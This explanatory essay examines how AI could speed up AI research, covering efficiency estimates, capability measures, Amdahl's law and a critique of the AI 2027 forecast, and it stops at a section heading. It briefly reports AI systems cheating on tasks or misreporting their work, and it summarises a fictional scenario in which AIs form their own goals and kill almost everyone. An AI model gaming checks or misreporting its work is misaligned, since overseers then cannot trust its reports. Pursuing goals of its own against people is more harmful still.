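# How AI Speeds Up AI Research, and How Forecasts of Rapid Progress Model It

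## What goes into AI progress and how its speed is measured

AI research is the work of making artificial intelligence systems more capable. It includes designing training methods, writing code, preparing data, running experiments and interpreting the results. Until recently, people did all of it. AI companies now also use their own systems to write code, analyse papers and generate training data, and many researchers expect later systems to handle the whole process.

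Researchers disagree about how much faster AI will improve if AI does the research. At one extreme, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate take place within months. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for very rapid progress that comes from AI improving its own software, with no additional hardware. Other researchers expect a modest speed-up, or one that soon fades. Much of the disagreement is about a few quantities that are hard to measure, and people often use the same words for different quantities.

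### The inputs

Research labour is the thinking, coding and analysis done by people or AI systems. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, and training compute is the computing power used in the final run that produces a model for release. Data, the fourth input, is the text, images and practice problems that a model learns from.

Some of these inputs have grown very quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. In 2024, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute, and final training runs used 10%.

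Labour and experiment compute together produce better methods. Researchers measure the quality of those methods by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training compute needed for a given capability falls. If a new method reaches last year's capability with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Better data also raises algorithmic efficiency, so the name is a little misleading.

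Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has 400 units, and its methods need only a third as much compute for the same result. The new training run would have taken 400 × 3 = 1,200 units with the old methods, so effective compute has grown twelvefold, although the company uses only four times as much compute. These growth rates are close to real ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of about 1.5-fold in computing power per dollar and 2.5-fold in spending by the gain in algorithms, and arrives at a deliberately cautious estimate of tenfold growth a year.

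### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

Outsiders can't count better methods the way they can count chips and spending, so researchers usually infer the gains from better methods from the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Published estimates of these gains range from about threefold to tenfold a year, partly because they count different things.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of past language models. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason step by step. Companies have put a great deal of effort into post-training since then.

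Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, arrived at about 3.5-fold by a different method. They started with the length of task that AI systems can complete, which also reflects post-training, and estimated its elasticity with respect to training compute, meaning the percentage by which it changes when compute rises by 1% and other inputs stay fixed. They compared models of different sizes within two families, whose training methods were nearly constant, and found an elasticity of about 0.45, which means that doubling compute lengthens the task by roughly 37%. Actual task lengths had grown much faster than the growth in compute would explain, and they credited the remainder to better methods. The estimate rests on only two model families, and its 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

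The tenfold figure is Ho's later best guess, published in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It covers all training, including post-training, and Ho gives it an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho relied on judgement because the literature is patchy and companies publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to measure the trend properly.

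Two other figures often appear alongside these but measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the least compute a developer needs to match a capability level others have already reached falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Followers can learn from the leaders' models, so catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running a finished model to reach a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and market competition. Running costs matter because they determine how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips.

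A more basic problem with all the training estimates is that multiplying efficiency by compute makes sense only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that it often does not. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations of the period, which Gundlach and colleagues tested in small training runs, accounted for a gain of less than tenfold, and the other innovations they surveyed contributed a further factor of less than ten. Much of the missing gain appeared only as the runs grew. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at one level of compute and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much.

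If this holds for the largest models, part of the progress that seems to come from research actually comes from bigger training runs, and AI researchers working with fixed hardware could not count on repeating it. However, the experiments were small, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of modern models.

The uncertainty matters a great deal for forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled three estimates of training efficiency and one of running efficiency into a central estimate of efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. In simulations of whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed hardware and staff, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together.

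### Three kinds of speed-up

When someone says that AI has made research "twice as fast", the claim can mean at least three things.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they produce with it. Software speed-up is how many times faster algorithmic efficiency grows because of AI. Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in some earlier period, whatever the cause.

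Labour uplift, software speed-up and overall acceleration can differ widely. In a hypothetical company, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. AI tools then give its staff a labour uplift of 2, but experiment compute stays the same. If the elasticity of research output to labour is 0.67, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite, doubling the labour multiplies research output by about 1.6. This software speed-up raises the growth of algorithmic efficiency from threefold to nearly sixfold a year. Training compute still grows fourfold, because the tools have not produced more chips. Effective compute therefore grows about 23-fold a year instead of twelvefold. On the logarithmic scale researchers usually use to plot such growth, the overall acceleration is only about 1.3.

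The last step depends on how much of AI progress comes from software. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute. If that is right, even a large software speed-up would speed up overall progress less than in the example. Nor can the software speed-up be inferred from overall acceleration alone. If one company's progress is estimated to have doubled in speed, a larger supply of chips could have contributed to the increase, as could AI researchers.

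Even labour uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa concludes that the uplift is above 2 under standard economic assumptions, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. METR's May 2026 survey also distinguishes speed from value. When AI helps people finish many tasks that they would not have thought worth doing without it, their speed can increase much more than the value of their work.

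### Two measures of capability

Overall acceleration requires some scale on which to plot capability over time. Two are in wide use.

The first is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR starts with more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent, a model equipped with tools, six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon measures difficulty, but people often misread it as how long an AI system can work unattended. Agents usually finish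 such tasks several times faster than a person.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR repeated the analysis with more tasks in January 2026, the long-run doubling time was almost unchanged at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 was only 131 days.

These tasks are tidier than most research, with clear instructions and a score that a computer can check. The human times come from professionals who knew no more of the background than a new hire would, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Automatic scoring can also overstate AI's abilities. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed its tests.

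By 2026 the time horizon measure was also running out of hard tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Stronger models have come out since, so the measure now does little to distinguish the newest ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, using a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Each model receives a capability number, and each benchmark receives a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

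1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. Epoch AI's methodology page compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, about 145. As a model moves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on the one with the steep slope. The calculation fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so it can place a model on the scale even if the model has been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

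Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The relationship Cunningham and colleagues use implies that ten times the training compute goes with about 15 more points. In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. A single number doesn't show how models differ between fields. In the September figures, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering, which is closer to the daily work of AI research.

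*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes it partly as a way to detect an acceleration caused by automated research. In *General capability*, an essay of August 2026, Gregory Lewis objects that the index cannot support this use, because benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. The size of an ECI point depends on modelling assumptions, much as with IQ, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as one from 160 to 170. A steeper line on the chart is therefore weaker evidence of faster progress than it looks, though the index is still useful because a sudden bend in a long trend is worth explaining.

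### Three positions

Forecasts such as *AI 2027* predict that runaway acceleration is near, because AI will soon be able to take over AI research. Economists such as Cunningham and colleagues argue that runaway acceleration depends on whether each gain in capability yields enough further research to keep progress speeding up with staff and hardware held constant. Sceptics who study how scientists work argue that the models misdescribe research, because knowledge does not grow simply in response to more labour and computing power.

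## How AI systems can speed up AI research

AI helps with some parts of research far more than others, so its overall effect depends on what the work consists of. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into six stages: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks, but its tasks are too broad to show what AI can do in a research team. Epoch AI lists more than sixty narrower tasks, in areas such as watching training runs for faults and keeping large groups of chips working.

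### From an idea to a trained model

Suppose a team at an AI company suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if its practice problems became harder as it improved. The team first finds out what others have tried. AI can search published papers and the company's own records, and check whether an earlier result holds up. A benchmark called CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can reproduce a paper's findings from its code and data. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how its Claude models contribute to research, reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

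Next, the team has to turn its hunch into a plan, with a way to measure how hard a problem is and a rule for when to move to harder ones. AI can propose dozens of versions of the plan in minutes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration in which an automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. Choosing which ideas deserve computing power takes research taste, and people still make most of those choices.

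To build the experiment, the team changes its training program to select problems by difficulty. Coding agents can make the change, write tests for it and fix whatever fails. The team also needs thousands of problems at each level, and AI can write those, along with programs that check the answers. The team then trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

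AI-made practice material matters more as other data runs short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Practice tasks work best in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer quickly. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment, so feedback is slower and more expensive.

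The team tries the idea on a small model first. Training jobs often crash or slow down for obscure reasons, and an agent can watch them overnight and look for the cause. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. But AI is less dependable than this example suggests. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

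If the small model scores higher with the new practice schedule, the team has to work out whether the schedule helped or the model just saw more practice problems. AI can suggest comparisons that distinguish the two explanations, run them and plot the results. The team still has to check the AI's work, because AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done.

An idea that passes early tests is tried on larger models, where wasted chip time costs more. AI can reduce this waste by rewriting the low-level code that controls how chips move and multiply numbers. Anthropic tests a closely related skill whenever it releases a model. It gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026,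 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

These figures show a large improvement in AI's ability to optimise code, but they don't mean that Anthropic can now train its own models 52 times as fast. The possible gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and engineers have usually put a lot of work into the code for a major training run.

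Finally, the company includes the method in the training run for its next model. A frontier run can take three months or more. Agents can monitor the run for faults, but they cannot make the existing chips finish it immediately.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents carried out most of this sequence themselves. The project tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring system. The result also did not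 transfer cleanly to the full-sized models Anthropic deploys.

### Faster thinking, more copies and better judgement

AI can add to research labour by thinking faster than people, by having many copies work at once, or by making better decisions. These gains speed up research by different amounts, even when each looks like "ten times the labour".

Suppose ten independent experiments each need one day of human thinking and coding, followed by one day on the chips. With enough chips, ten researchers can finish them all in two days. A single researcher who works ten times as fast can also finish in two days, by preparing all ten on the first day and starting each as soon as it is ready.

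The results are very different if each experiment depends on the outcome of the one before. A single researcher at normal speed needs 20 days. One who is ten times as fast needs 11 days, one in total for thinking and ten for running the experiments on the chips. Ten researchers at normal speed still need 20 days, because nobody can design the second experiment until the first has finished. They could test ten variants at every step, but only with ten times the experiment compute. Researchers in large groups also duplicate each other's work and spend time sharing what they learn.

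Making researchers faster does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they still have to wait for computing power. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Redwood Research takes that to mean working about 40 times as fast, which it thinks would much more than double the pace. Neither figure is a direct measurement, and the gap between them shows how uncertain the link is between researchers' speed and the pace of progress.

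Better judgement also helps by reducing the number of experiments needed for each discovery. If a researcher learns to pick ideas that work one time in five instead of one in ten, the same chips yield twice as many discoveries. Adding more copies of an AI researcher doesn't improve this success rate if they all choose equally badly. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that even a huge number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius. If so, counting copies would understate the value of a more capable model.

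The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but they could run far more copies of an AI model that does research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a range from 2 million to 200 million.

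This estimate assumes that AI systems expert at research will need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that all the chips available for running models, including those that serve customers, will be used for research. And 20 million researchers would not produce thousands of times as much progress, since they would all need chips for their experiments and many would have to wait for one another's results.

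### The cap set by the remaining steps

Suppose the practice-problem project takes ten weeks, and AI can do eight weeks of that work. If AI does its share ten times as fast, the project takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 weeks, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other two weeks of work would remain, so speeding up AI's share can make the project at most five times as fast.

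This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, and the steps follow one another, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As AI gets faster at its share p of the work, the overall speed-up approaches a limit of 1 / (1 − p). That limit is fivefold when AI can do 80% of the work, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Automating the last few tasks can therefore matter more than automating all the earlier ones, and progress may look modest until AI can do nearly all the work.

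Anthropic has already met this problem. As Claude wrote more code, human reviewers could not keep up. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. So AI can partly relieve a bottleneck that it has created. Staff also now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

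Anthropic argues that AI would greatly speed up research even if it never became good at choosing what to study. It says that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still did that part, and it was 5% of the work, research could go at most 20 times faster, even with AI doing the rest instantly. But this estimate counts only the work that people do. Experiments also take time to run on chips, so researchers freed from coding may spend most of their time waiting for results.

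The cap is less rigid than the formula implies, because teams can reorganise their work. While one training run is in progress, researchers can prepare another, provided that they have enough chips. Some tasks may also become unnecessary. For example, Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers might not need to write memos summarising results if they have other ways to communicate. It also warns that future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case a list of today's tasks would be a poor guide to the work that remains.

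### How improvements in software feed back

Forecasts of very rapid progress depend on a loop in which AI systems help a company build a better model, and the company then uses that model as a better or larger group of researchers. The loop can repeat quickly because the company can run improved software almost immediately on the chips it already has.

Chan and colleagues make one of the most complete cases that this could lead to a software intelligence explosion. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They name four things that could prevent such an explosion: new ideas become harder to find, experiments and training need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes simply take time.

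The model represents the difficulty of finding ideas with a single number, the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, progress speeds up because each improvement in software adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one; if it is below 1, progress slows down. Historical estimates from three areas of AI research have central values from 1.2 to 1.9. If the model uses averages from those estimates and assumes that AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

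That calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data, and its inputs are very uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The result also depends on the starting speed. A first doubling in 4.5 months means that algorithmic efficiency is growing more than sixfold a year. With the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training, the same calculation gives about 29 months. Chan and colleagues point out that the historical estimates may also be too high, because compute was growing rapidly at the time.

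The evidence on the other obstacles is thinner. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on compute and have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. Companies could partly avoid long runs by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, but nobody knows how far that can go. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet made research productive enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

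### Slower loops through chips and money

AI can also increase the supply of computing power by helping engineers find chip layouts that do more calculations for the same cost or energy. Chan and colleagues cite AlphaChip, Google DeepMind's system for arranging the components of a chip, as a sign that this has begun. Better chips let companies train better models, which can then help design the next chips.

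Each turn of this loop takes much longer than a software improvement, because after AI has helped design a chip, a factory still has to make it and a data centre has to install it. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

AI could also speed up chip production. Better robots could automate more of the manufacturing, so that factories made more chips even if the designs stayed the same. This would require progress in robotics and a lot of physical construction. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing and the expansion of electricity grids among the possible limits on AI progress, and more intelligent software cannot remove such limits quickly.

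In the revenue loop, a better model earns more money from customers, and the company spends some of it on chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their economic analysis because it could relieve the shortages that hold back the software loop. But the money helps only as fast as suppliers can deliver. If AI companies together try to buy more chips than factories can make, part of the extra revenue goes to higher prices.

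The software and revenue loops need not speed up together. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad capabilities that make AI valuable across the economy. AI could become much better at improving its own training methods without improving as much at the work customers pay for. Research might then accelerate for a while with little effect on revenue, leaving an AI company little new money to buy the chips its AI researchers need.

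Combining the loops could still produce very fast growth. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which AI automates research on both software and hardware, and growth can become explosive if automation spreads quickly enough in both, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. This is a possibility under the model's assumptions, and there is little evidence on which tasks will stay hard.

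### How far companies have automated the work

Coding has changed the most. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure covers finished code and leaves out many of the scripts that researchers write for experiments. It also gives little information about who decided what the code should do.

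Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, looks beyond code to AI research as a whole. It uses the scale that Epoch AI proposed with its list of tasks:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up |
| 2 | Assists: it speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives |
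| 3 | Collaborates: it does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: it does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises |
| 5 | Works on its own, with little or no human involvement |

By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

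Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Because AI made the judgements, the exact percentages may be inaccurate, but small grading errors would not explain a rise from below 1% to 26% in six months. The index does not measure how much faster research has become, which under Amdahl's law depends on how long the remaining human work takes.

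OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. These numbers measure activity, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.

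The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though OpenAI had more compute by then. Researchers had begun to rely on agents for technical help. Attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning so far. Over six months, people had to intervene to guide the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

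## How the AI 2027 forecast was built, and the criticism of its arithmetic

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might take over AI research. In the story, AI tools make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. A year later a fictional company, OpenBrain, has almost fully automated coding, and China steals its model. The AI systems then improve themselves until, by the end of 2027, they are much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the systems have goals of their own, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and builds AI that shares human goals.

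The authors never presented 2027 as certain. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The median can be later than the most likely year because the forecasts have long tails. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over later decades, 2027 is the most likely single year, although the event will probably come later.

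The probabilities are in research supplements to the story. Lifland said the team finished the supplements on dates so late that changing the story would have taken a lot of work. The calculations affected the spacing of some milestones but mainly explained the team's reasoning. They are therefore not independent evidence for the story, and an error in them does not refute it.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

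The turning point of the story is the arrival of a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers writing and running experiments but not choosing which to run.

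Their simpler method extends METR's trend in time horizons. They defined the horizon as the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and estimated how long it must be for a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real tasks, but raised the figure to ten years to allow for differences between METR's tests and real work. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

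The forecasters also chose a doubling time of 4.5 months for the horizon, between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and the roughly 3.5 months seen since 2024. If the doubling time stays constant, which is exponential growth, going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work (240 hours) takes about ten doublings, or 45 months. Reaching ten years of work (20,000 hours) takes just over sixteen doublings, or about 73 months.

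The dates are much earlier if growth is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling then takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Jurkovic's threshold is 29 months away under this assumption. Lifland's is 37 months away, three years sooner than with a constant doubling time. Lifland gave exponential and faster-than-exponential growth a 45% chance each, while Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both gave a 10% chance to growth that slows down.

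The AI 2027 forecasters had two main reasons for expecting doublings to get quicker. First, the recent trend was faster than the long-run trend, though this rested on few data points. They also thought that people find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Someone who can plan a month's work and correct their own mistakes already has most of the skills needed for two months' work.

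Finally, they adjusted the date for three other factors. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they have released. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. AI made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start, and Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. This speedup applied to only half of AI progress, because the other half came from growth in compute. Across thousands of simulated runs with different values, Lifland's median date was August 2027.

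### Adding up the gaps between a benchmark and real work

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR built. The best AI score was then about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average with eight hours per task. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming that scores would level off at around 2, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

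An AI with that score still could not replace a company's engineers, because the benchmark's tasks are short, involve little existing code and let the AI check its score at any time. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed estimates from its professional forecasters.

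| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

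These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The ranges around the medians are very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for work without supplied tests, for example, ran from less than one month to 45 months. The median dates for a superhuman coder, which allow for help from AI, were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

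The forecasters then adjusted for events outside the model. Their overall medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to after 2050. FutureSearch explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that it added about a year, mainly because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and those companies might not prioritize building a superhuman coder.

Nobody can check this method's list of gaps until AI has closed them. A critic in the discussion of *Comments on AI 2027* argues that forecasters have usually discovered further gaps once AI has passed the original ones. Someone replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but concedes that people once thought playing chess would require general intelligence. The AI 2027 forecasters did allow for overlooked gaps, but they had little basis for deciding how large the allowance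 should be.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long AI would take to go from superhuman coding to superintelligence. They assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and that training compute stops growing. For each step they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI, then divide by the software speed-up that AI would provide.

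| Milestone | Human-only years to the next milestone | Software speed-up | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, but 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many copies | 19 | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 95 | 250 | November 2027 |
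| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | – | 2,000 | April 2028 |

If the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher needs four years of human-only progress, it takes about 4.8 months with AI's help. AI makes research 5 times as fast at the start of the step and 25 times as fast at the end, and the speed-up grows by a constant percentage for each unit of progress. The first year's worth of progress takes 2 months, the second 1.3, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6. The 15% chance that the step takes no time lowers the median to about 4 months, which is why the dates in the table move from March to July.

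The human-only years are mostly guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, and a 25% chance that it would only need new kinds of training tasks to become one, which would take people about two years to build. In the remaining 60% of cases, it would need much more computing power for training or a scientific advance, and they allowed about five years for either. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises this as educated guesswork.

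The starting speed-up of 5 also comes from guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times as fast but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments. They then estimated how much the extra coding could help by letting a company concentrate its chips on one project at a time, run smaller experiments, waste less compute and design richer tests. They reduced the result slightly because copies of one AI would share blind spots. This gave 5.8, and they used 5.

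When the forecasters applied the same method to a superhuman AI researcher, they got a speedup of 417 times, which they rejected as too high. They used 25 instead, which fitted two estimates based on surveys. One estimate assumed that if researchers worked 30 times as fast on the same chips, progress would be 7 times as fast. They multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then reduced the result for lack of diversity and got 26. The 2.5 drew on answers from eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 7 is also slightly wrong, since the formula they used gives nearly 8.

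Later steps take more human-only years because ideas become harder to find. In the forecast, people would have put in about 10 years of research effort by the time AI matched a company's median researcher, and 15 by the time it matched the best, a 50% increase. The next step is defined as twice as large, so total effort must grow by 50% twice more, from 15 years to about 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table.

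Progress in the forecast is fast because the assumed speed-up grows more quickly than the difficulty. With the rising speed-ups in the table, the 19 years of work take less than four months and the 95 years take about two months. If the speed-up stayed at 25, the same work would take about nine months and nearly four years. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't include uncertainty about the speed-ups in their simulation, so the real uncertainty is larger than they calculated. Even so, their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

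### titotal's objections

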